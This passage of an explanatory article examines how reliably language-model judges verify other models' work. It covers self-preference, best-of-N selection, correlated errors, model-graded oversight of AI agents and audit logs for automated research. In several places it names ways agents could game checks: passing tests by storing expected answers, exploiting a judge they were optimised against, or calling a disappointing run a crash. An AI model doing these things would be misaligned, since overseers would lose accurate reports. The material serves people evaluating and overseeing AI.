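| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewers were barely better than chance at telling which patches would work. Self-preference doesn't explain their overconfidence. GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for other models' patches, but Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's patches than for its own. The reviewers were overconfident in every combination of reviewer and patch author.

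### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit authorship labels. In a fresh context, they told the judge that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or left the author unstated. A judge's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions, far less than they shifted when the patch appeared in the judge's own earlier turn.

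Chae and colleagues found that changing only the label on a selection changes how a model rates it. They took sets of story elements that a judge model had rated about equally and described each as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Ratings were 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale with the "own" label than with the "other" label, whichever model had made the selection. Six of the ten judges both raised their ratings for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's.

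The two results conflict less than they seem to. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by only 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, less than the half-point differences that Khullar and colleagues considered small. The label raised ratings of novelty but slightly lowered ratings of feasibility, so it didn't make the judge uniformly more generous. The tasks also differ, since whether code is insecure is largely a factual matter, while the appeal of a story leaves more room for a label to influence the verdict. Research hypotheses probably fall somewhere in between. Removing the label is easy, so a system that ranks its own hypotheses should do so and also use a fresh context.

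### Choosing among several answers to one question

Models often write several answers to one question, and a judge picks the best, a method called best-of-N selection. The judge has to rank answers to the same question, which is harder than telling good answers from bad ones across many questions.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama models wrote the answers, so GPT-5 was not rating its own work. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would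 have produced.

The overall correlation is misleading because most of the variation lies between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and GPT-5's scores reflect this. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but they don't help anyone choose between answers to one prompt. If scores and quality followed a joint normal distribution, choosing answers by score would achieve a share of the possible improvement equal to the correlation within prompts. That share would be 27%, fairly close to the observed 21%. Using the overall correlation instead would predict 47%.

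GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and its choices between the two achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. These figures include some deliberately bad answers that were easy to reject, and direct comparison helped less reliably in stricter tests with four answers.

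A weak judge also gives an inflated score to the answer it selects, as the winner's curse formula predicts. Anyone using best-of-N selection should therefore measure the correlation within questions, the share of ties and how often the judge picks the best answer. A few hundred questions with known answers can provide these figures.

### Checking again and again

Repeated checks add little evidence if the judge tends to give the same verdict each time. If the lenient judge above accepted an answer in five independent checks, the odds that the answer is right would rise to 1.5 × 1.9^5, or about 37, which is a probability of 97%. But if the judge gives the same verdict every time, the last four checks add nothing and the probability stays at 74%. A user who counts the five checks as independent is then overconfident by 23 percentage points.

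Evidence from 2026 suggests that repeated checks are often closer to the second case. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examines claims in biographies and finds that agreement between repeated answers is a poor substitute for stated confidence, because separately generated answers often contain the same error. Jin and colleagues had vision-language models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the model, and only 1.5 to 5.9% were corrected.

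Discussion among several agents can also entrench errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. After seeing one another's answers, the agents sometimes began to agree on a wrong one, and further rounds often strengthened that agreement. A wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed discussions but only 8% of successful ones. Group pressure may explain part of this, so these results are weaker evidence about a single model that checks itself.

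*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test, comparing models that build on their own earlier answers over five turns with models that answer the same question afresh each time. It measures calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. GPT-5.2's calibration error nearly doubled, to 0.63, when it built on its own answers. On open-ended questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error stayed at about 0.33 when it built on its own answers but fell almost to zero when it answered afresh. Claude's error showed no steady rise. The published statistics suggest samples of only about 15 questions, so the differences between models are uncertain.

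Such drift may occur partly because a model's confidence depends on the answer it has already given. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) finds that models become more confident in an earlier answer, and less likely to change it, when it is shown to them as their own. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), replacing a model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer changed the model's stated confidence about as much as replacing it with the correct answer.

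More checking does not always raise confidence. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of the chance of success while coding agents were still working. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which left Claude too pessimistic. The estimates fell by similar amounts for successful and failed attempts, so the added doubt was hardly more informative than added confidence.

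Longer reasoning gives mixed results too. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence about climate statements rose from 6 to 21 points as its reasoning budget grew. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that on questions with many valid solutions, more reflection helped models find more of the solutions and reduced their overconfidence. Further reasoning can help a model notice what is missing from a list, but when the model has to give a single verdict, it may only produce more arguments for that verdict.

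### When self-verification helps

Self-verification works best when checking an answer is a different and easier task than finding it. For example, a solution to an equation can be checked by substitution, without solving the equation again. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that verification helped most in mathematics and logic, although the gains from self-verification were small on every kind of task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that rechecking answers helped several models identify their right answers to school science questions, but was unreliable and sometimes harmful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

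Self-verification also helps with careless mistakes. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) adds an explicit critique before a model revises its answer. This raised a small model's score on one set of competition problems from 27.5% to 32.5%, and a larger mathematics model's from 65.0% to 67.5%. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers an explanation for the smaller gain. Calculation slips made up 62% of errors by the older GPT-3.5 but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The rest included mistakes in setting up the problem, which a model is less likely to notice when it rereads its work. If this is right, self-verification will correct a smaller share of errors as models improve.

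A more specific question can make the judge more selective. Jin and colleagues had the model answer again without seeing its first answer. When the two answers differed, they turned the difference into a narrow question about the image, such as which side a finding was on. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule then decided whether to keep the original answer. This method rejected 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones. Applied to the answers accepted by the lenient judge above, those rates would raise the share that are correct from 74% to only about 77%.

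When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewer models to look for bugs before estimating success, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates equally for working and failing patches, so subtracting a constant from every estimate would have worked as well. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered estimates more for failing patches, which suggests that the reviewers found real problems, but neither difference was statistically significant.

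Some reported gains from self-correction come from how the answers were scored. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in an answer's content from changes in its format. Almost all of the variation in apparent self-correction came from whether the scoring program could read the answer. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), repeated attempts to locate objects in images seemed to raise accuracy by 2.4 points, but only because the evaluation used the correct answers to pick the best attempt. Without those answers, which a real user wouldn't have, the best policy was to make only one attempt. A fair test scores the answer the system would deliver, and counts right answers that become wrong as well as wrong ones that become right. By that standard, self-correction gave Gemma a real but modest gain on the trivia questions, from 75.5% to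 79.2% accuracy.

To apply Bayes' rule to a particular system, the user needs a sample of its proposer's answers whose correctness is known, and has to present them to the judge exactly as the system will. Using invented errors or another model's errors can make the judge seem more accurate than it is. The number of wrong answers in the sample matters most. If the judge accepts 50 of 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate is about 40% to 60%. With the other figures from the opening example, an accepted answer is between 70% and 78% likely to be right.

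## Choosing a judge whose errors are independent of the proposer's

A model that checks its own work accepts too many of its own mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to use a different judge. How much this helps depends on the new judge's accuracy and on whether it errs on the same items as the proposer.

### What independence requires

The judge's errors are independent of the proposer's if, among items with the same true answer, the judge is equally likely to be wrong whether the proposer was right or wrong. The definition holds the true answer fixed because two accurate models agree on most items simply by both being right.

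Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two models that assess the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept it with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, and disagreement between them exposes 90% of the better model's errors. With ρ = 0.25, both accept 2.1%, and disagreement exposes only 57%. If the better model errs only where the other one does, both accept 5% and disagreement exposes none. The same calculation applies to a proposer and a judge if asserting a false claim counts as the proposer's error.

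Two models can make the same errors even when they have nothing in common, because some items are harder than others. Suppose half of the false claims are so obvious that neither model ever accepts them, and each model accepts 20% of the rest, independently of the other. Each then accepts 10% of all false claims, and both accept 2%, twice the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all false claims. A user should therefore measure a judge's error rate on items the proposer gets wrong, which tend to be the hard ones.

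That measurement requires items with known answers. Without them, a user can still check four conditions that make shared errors less likely. The most valuable is that the judge has evidence the proposer lacked. In the version of the job-training trial where trained participants fill in the income form more completely, a judge with payroll tax records could detect the false effect, while a second model reading the same form could not.

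Choosing a judge that was trained differently from the proposer also helps make their errors more independent. The user can ask which base model, training text and fine-tuning were used for each system. Brand names are a poor guide, since one company's product may run on another's model.

The judge should not see the proposer's reasoning or stated confidence. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer can lead the judge to make the same mistake, much as Pitre and colleagues' agents began to agree on wrong answers after reading one another's. The user can check that both are left out by reading the exact text the judge receives. The exception is a task such as a written proof, where the judge has to assess the reasoning itself.

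Finally, the judge should not have been used to optimise the proposer or its answers. If a developer trains the proposer on the judge's scores, or a system rewrites each answer until the judge accepts it, the wrong answers that remain are the ones this judge fails to detect. A log of every query to the judge, including those made during training, shows whether this has happened. If the search needs a judge to guide it, a second judge that the search never queries can make the final decision.

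A judge that tosses a coin would meet all four conditions, so independence is no substitute for accuracy.

### What shared error costs a panel

Users often average several judges' scores to reduce error. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The average of n scores then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m independent judges, it would be σ²/m, so averaging n correlated judges reduces error variance as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

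| Error correlation | Five judges are worth | Any number of judges is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading models together gave only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

Repeated runs of one model usually share their mistakes. In line with this, Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging scores across models from several providers consistently beat averaging repeated runs of one model, and that two cheap models together often beat a single run of an expensive one. But models from Anthropic gave very similar judgments, so using several of them as judges would add little.

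The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item. If every judge overrates long answers by half a point, their average score for long answers will also be half a point too high, no matter how many judges there are.

### How similar models' errors are

The correlations 0.25 and 0.77 in the table come from two studies published in 2026, and they differ partly because the studies define error differently.

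The lower figure comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. Each model judged claims from five datasets, and an error meant accepting a false claim. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.25 after the researchers adjusted the models' thresholds to offset a tendency to answer yes. None of the models had written the claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges another's output.

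The higher figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the mean to 0.78.

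Much of this correlation could arise without any shared misconception. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters guess at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.80. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect.

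The 0.77 correctly describes how little these forecasts gain from averaging, but part of the error that remains comes from the unpredictability of the events, which no choice of judge can reduce. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared error.

Two studies from 2025 found that better models make more correlated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on a public Stanford one. The average was 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% on the Stanford leaderboard, where it would give 33%.

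On the Stanford leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 points more often than other pairs, all else being equal. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so 13.5 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company (7 points) or an architecture (8 points) mattered more than the same difference in accuracy (5 points). Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the link with accuracy, because two accurate models that both answer a mislabeled question correctly appear to share an error.

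Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also find that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 81% of questions. If they agree on 90% instead, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.46 with unrounded inputs. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that split 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 between two options count as nearly identical.

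| Study | Models | Measure of shared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open-weight models | Correlation of wrong acceptances, among false claims | 0.25 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Correlation of forecast minus outcome | 0.77 |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 and 71 models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42% and 60% |
| Goel and colleagues | Language models on multiple-choice questions | Agreement beyond that of equally accurate independent models | Rises with capability |

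Only the two correlations can be used in the panel formula. Kim and colleagues' figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. Goel and colleagues' measure has the advantage of counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike a plain correlation of errors.

### What similar errors do to a judge's marks

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Suppose a judge would answer 80% of questions correctly, and the model it marks answers 60% correctly. If their errors were independent on four-option questions, their answers would match 51% of the time, and the judge would underrate the model. But suppose both are right on 57% of the questions and both are wrong on 17%, with the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The judge then marks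 67% of the model's answers as correct, 7 points too many.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark another's. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight models mark free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled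 for accuracy. Barring a model from judging its own answers therefore removes self-preference but not its bias towards similar models.

### Different families and internal probes

The most common precaution is to choose a judge from another model family. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, this reduced the correlation between two models' errors but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim. The researchers measured both with probes, simple classifiers trained to read from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairs from the same family had an error correlation of 0.36 and jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 0.26 and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the other type, pairs from different families jointly accepted slightly more false claims than pairs from the same family, 8.9% against 8.4%.

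The benefit is small because, by the formula for joint errors, the correlation accounts for only about half of the jointly accepted false claims. The rest come from the two error rates, so a less accurate judge from another family can easily add more errors than its lower correlation removes. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the particular pair is far more informative than knowing which families the two models come from.

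Researchers also used probes to test whether models that give the same wrong answer still differ internally. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 13.3% for their stated answers and 9.1% for the probes. Nearly all of this drop came from the probes' greater accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were no less correlated (0.28) than those in the stated answers (0.25). The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but used the models' answers as they were.

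Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check for shared error that needs no labels. The user gives two judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so if both judges do this, they share an error. Suppose two judges both accept the false statement in ten pairs. If they also both accept the true statement in six of those pairs, the check detects six of the ten shared errors.

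The other four go undetected because the judges reject the true statement and accept the false one, which looks the same as a correct pair of verdicts. The check therefore gives only a minimum for the share of accepted statements that are false, and this minimum is low when the judges are consistent. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the statements two models jointly accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2 to 11% false. Even the minimum isn't guaranteed if a badly written pair contains two true statements.

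### Judges that bring in something new

A model from another family has different gaps in its knowledge, but it can still judge only from what it knows. In three small experiments, Zietsman (2026) compared this kind of review with running the code. Each experiment used five short programs, with one planted bug in each program. AI reviewers read each program five times without being told what it should do, and separate automated tests checked its output against the result the rules require.

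Claude found every textbook bug, such as a wrong leap-year rule. It did worse when the code violated only the conventions of a particular profession. In one program that estimated interest rates between two dates, it missed the wrong formula all five times and declared the code correct.

The third experiment used four reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which ran on a Claude model. One program swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini noticed the swap in all five of its readings, but the other three reviewers never did, and Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule. All four reviewers missed the second bug, a violation of a rule about which medical codes can serve as a main diagnosis, in all 20 readings.

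The automated tests caught every bug in all three experiments, but this was almost guaranteed because whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. Zietsman describes the results as directional evidence only. A more informative result came by accident in the second experiment, where the comments in the programs at first stated the relevant conventions. This gave the reviewers a rule to check the code against, so Zietsman had to remove the comments to test unaided review. Giving a model judge the rule book, the data dictionary or the original measurements is an easy way to supply evidence the proposer lacked.

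| Judge | Errors it can remove | Errors it can still share with the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | Bias towards its own earlier turn | Everything the model doesn't know |
| Another model family | Gaps peculiar to one family | Misconceptions common in training text |
| Running the code | Wrong output on the tested inputs | Missing tests, or tests that encode the same mistake |
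| Laboratory test | False beliefs about how the world behaves | A flawed experimental design |
| Proof checker | Invalid reasoning | A formal statement that differs from the claim |

The last three judges use something other than a language model's output, but the proposer can still weaken each of them. For example, if it writes the tests for its own code, it will probably forget the same cases in both. Zietsman cites work in which tests written by models focused on the mistakes models make and neglected the more varied mistakes of human programmers.

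The result of a laboratory test does not depend on any model's training. In the ZAP70 example, switching off the gene in cells and measuring interleukin-2 would help show whether the gene regulates interleukin-2 or is merely active in the same tissue, which existing data could not show. But if the editing also damages the cells, interleukin-2 may fall for that reason alone. Laboratory results also vary by chance, so an agent that runs many experiments needs the same corrections for multiple tests as one that searches a dataset.

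### Why search is harmless with an exact checker

A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Unless the checker itself has a fault, it never accepts an invalid proof, whereas a judge that is merely accurate still can.

Suppose a claim is false and an agent submits 1,000 arguments for it to a judge whose errors are independent across arguments. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad arguments, it is practically certain to accept at least one. If it wrongly accepts only 0.1%, the chance is still 63%. A judge that never accepts a bad argument will be right however many the agent submits.

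The agent can therefore search for any length of time, choose attempts for any reason and discard failures without recording them, and an accepted proof is no weaker for it. In a statistical test, by contrast, every unrecorded attempt would matter. An agent that fails to find a proof has not shown that the claim is false.

An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the claim the user cares about. Suppose an agent must write a sorting program and prove that it works. The formal statement requires only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the checker correctly accepts the proof. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

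Searching through many programs can make this kind of error more likely, because the first program the agent can prove correct may be a useless one that satisfies a flawed formal statement. The user should finalize the statement before the search starts and have someone other than the proposer write or review it. It also helps to test the statement on examples. For sorting, a working program should satisfy it, while programs that drop, repeat or invent items should not.

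Tests that run code check a program exactly, but only on the inputs they include, so a program can pass by storing the expected answers. Keeping some tests hidden from the agent guards against this, as long as the agent doesn't get repeated feedback from them.

### Correcting a judge with trusted labels

Most claims have no exact checker. If a fallible judge has to assess them, the user can measure the judge's errors on a sample that people have labelled carefully, and use those error rates to correct its figures.

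Suppose a judge approves 80% of a proposer's outputs. On the labelled sample, it accepts 95% of the good outputs and 40% of the bad ones. If g is the true share of good outputs, the judge approves a share 0.95g + 0.40(1 − g). Setting this equal to 0.80 gives g = 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. In general,

g = (q − b)/(a − b)

where q is the judge's approval rate and, as before, a and b are the shares of good and bad outputs it accepts. Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct a disease survey for errors in the diagnostic test.

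The estimate of g is only as precise as the two error rates. If the 40% comes from 100 bad outputs, its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%, so g could be between 67% and 77%. The formula becomes useless when the judge barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. With a = 85% and b = 75%, an error of one point in the approval rate changes g by ten points.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, serves the same purpose without estimating a and b separately. The user has the judge score a large number of outputs and has people label a random sample of them. The estimate is the judge's average score over all the outputs, plus the average amount by which the human labels exceed the judge's scores in the labelled sample.

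For example, a judge approves 80% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200, it approves 164 (82%), while human reviewers label 150 (75%) as good. The judge's approval rate is 7 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all the outputs is 80 − 7 = 73%. The labels alone would have given 75%, but the judge approved more of the sample than of the full set, which indicates that the sample happened to be slightly better than the rest. The method adjusts for this. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the labels correct the judge's errors.

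The number of labels this saves depends on the correlation r between the judge's scores and the labels. With the best weighting of the scores and a very large number of unlabelled outputs, the variance is multiplied by 1 − r². For the judge that accepts 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, r² is 0.375, so 125 labels give the same precision as 200 would without the judge's scores.

Savings of this size are close to what a user can expect. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. A model judge can therefore supplement human labels but not replace them, especially for the strongest models, which have no more accurate model to judge them.

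### Labels must come from the selected outputs

Both corrections assume that the labelled items are representative of the outputs being judged, so Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each combination of model and judge separately.

Selection changes the judge's error rates even when the proposer and judge stay the same. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of good outputs and, in a random sample of first drafts, 20% of bad ones. The system then revises its drafts with the judge's feedback. The judge still accepts 95% of good outputs, but it now accepts 40% of the bad ones that remain. If it approves 80% of the revised drafts, a user who corrects with the old 20% rate will estimate that (0.80 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 80% are good, which is the same as the uncorrected approval rate. The true share is 73%.

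In the extreme case, the system delivers only outputs that the judge has approved. Every delivered output, good or bad, then has the same verdict, so the verdict can't be used to tell them apart. To estimate the share that are good, the user has to have people label a random sample of the delivered outputs. If 146 of 200 are good, the estimate is 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 79%.

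People who label the sample should not see the judge's verdict, or they may adopt it. They also need better evidence than the judge had. If they read the same summary and miss the same flaw, the correction will use their wrong labels as ground truth.

### When models grade other models' work

These problems matter most in model-graded oversight, where developers use models to check other models' behaviour or measure their work. Developers often send an item to a human reviewer when two models disagree about it. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the false claims that the better one accepted, so a reviewer who saw only the disagreements would miss the rest.

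Some of the review time should therefore go to items on which the models agree. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to rank these items by their likelihood of being shared errors. Of the top-ranked tenth, 31 to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5 to 18% of a random selection. The classifier worked much less well on datasets it had not been trained on. Reviewing the top-ranked items helps find mistakes, but they are not a random sample, so a user who needs an error rate also has to label some randomly chosen items.

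Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appeared in September, and Campbell (2026) reported it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

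This arrangement meets few of the conditions for independence. The rater and the model that did the work come from the same company and probably had similar training. Apollo Research's finding suggests that a second Anthropic model would add little. The rater may also interpret "leading" a piece of work as Claude does, which may differ from how a reader understands it.

The February figure is somewhat reassuring. A rater that wrongly credits Claude with a share b of the work people lead will report at least about b, even if Claude leads nothing. The February total was below 1%, so b was below about 1% then. If the same rater judged both months and b did not change, Claude's true share in August was at least (0.26 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 25%.

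But b may well have risen. Claude probably took part in many more tasks by August, which would give the rater more borderline cases. If the rater recognised 90% of the work Claude led and wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the rest, the true share would be 20%. The error could also go the other way. If the rater recognised only 70% of the work Claude led and wrongly credited Claude with 1% of the rest, the true share would be 36%.

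Outside checks could narrow this range. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measures such as these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) already examines a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. This kind of access gives an outside evaluator evidence that a model rater may lack, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's reading of it.

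Checking the 26% figure directly would require less disclosure. Anthropic could draw a random sample of the August work, including items that the model rated as led by people, and have an outside evaluator decide who led each one without seeing the model's rating. It would have to publish only the definition of "led" and counts comparing the two sets of verdicts. With 200 items, the evaluator's labels alone would estimate the share to within about 6 percentage points.

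## Auditing a complete automated research system

Some AI systems now carry out whole research projects. They read the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments, rank the results and write a paper. Each step keeps some candidates and drops others. If earlier steps kept a candidate because of lucky results, even an accurate, independent judge can reach the wrong verdict, so an auditor has to trace a claim through every step.

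### Where selection enters

Suppose a system looks for a better way to classify images. It proposes 40 methods, writes five versions of each, and trains every version with three random seeds (starting numbers that make each training run slightly different). This produces 600 test scores. If each score has independent noise of 1 point and none of the methods helps, the best score will still exceed the average by about 3.1 points. The finished paper may mention only that score.

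| Stage | What the system selects | What the log must record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Papers that the model sees | Search terms, all papers found, those dropped, and any retractions or failed replications |
| Proposing | Hypotheses that go forward | Every hypothesis, including rejected ones, with the prompt and model version |
| Experimenting | Datasets, measures, runs and when to stop | Every run, including crashed and discarded ones, and every look at test results |
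| Ranking | Candidates that survive | Every comparison, the losers' scores, who or what judged them, and what the judge saw |
| Writing | Results that appear in the paper | The run behind each number, and the results left out |

The log should include crashed runs, because an agent that restarts after a disappointing result may describe the first attempt as a technical failure. It should also include every time the agent looked at the test results, even if it changed nothing afterwards, because it might have changed something if the results had been worse.

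A program should log the agent's runs as they happen, rather than the agent writing the log from memory. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a program that records each run's command, start and finish times, any errors, and hashes of the output files (short codes that reveal later changes). An agent could still run something outside this program, so an auditor should compare the log with the provider's bills for computing and model use.

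According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers release the code for 83% of systems but the seeds and traces for only 38%. With the code alone, an outsider may be able to repeat the final experiment but can't count the experiments that came before it.

### Ranking by debate and by surprise

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, ranks hypotheses through debates between its own agents. A scientist sets a research goal, and the system generates hypotheses, reviews them and compares them in pairs. Another agent then combines or rewrites the leading ideas, as PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* explains. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the ranking as a tournament with chess-style Elo ratings, which rise or fall with each win or loss. Under the usual formula, a hypothesis rated A beats one rated B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B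 − A)/400)), so a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning.

The rating estimates an idea's chance of persuading this particular judge. More debates make the estimate more precise, but if the judge favours familiar mechanisms, the extra debates only measure that preference more precisely. The rewriting step also optimises ideas to persuade the same judge, which makes the judge's later verdicts less reliable.

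Laboratory experiments supported some of the co-scientist's suggestions for leukaemia drugs in cell cultures and for liver fibrosis treatments in small lab-grown liver tissues. It also proposed a mechanism of gene transfer between bacteria that matched a result researchers had found but not yet published. These successes show that some of its ideas are good, but they are weaker evidence that its ranking works, because the researchers did not test a random sample of low-ranked ideas for comparison. Google did check the ratings on science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct, but new hypotheses may be harder to judge. Nature Asia reports that the developers want a scientist always involved. The scientist's choice of which ideas to test is another selection step, and the log should include it.

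AutoDiscovery, from the nonprofit Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), explores a dataset without a research question from the user and ranks findings by how much they change a language model's beliefs. Before each experiment, it repeatedly asks the model whether the hypothesis is true and estimates the model's belief from the answers. It does this again after showing the model the result. The reward is the Bayesian surprise, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the later belief distribution is from the earlier one. A change from 20% to 80% earns a much larger reward than a change from 75% to 80%. The system then searches more among hypotheses related to the surprising ones.

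Ranking results by how much they surprise the model is a sensible way to find things worth investigating, but it favours false positives. With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, about 6% of significant results are false if half of the hypotheses are true, but 36% are false if only a tenth are. Significant results for unlikely hypotheses are also the most surprising, so if the model's initial beliefs are reasonably accurate, false findings will be concentrated at the top of the list.

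In the 2025 paper that introduced AutoDiscovery, domain experts found about two-thirds of the system's discoveries surprising. This supports the claim that the system can surprise experts, but it doesn't show that the discoveries are true.

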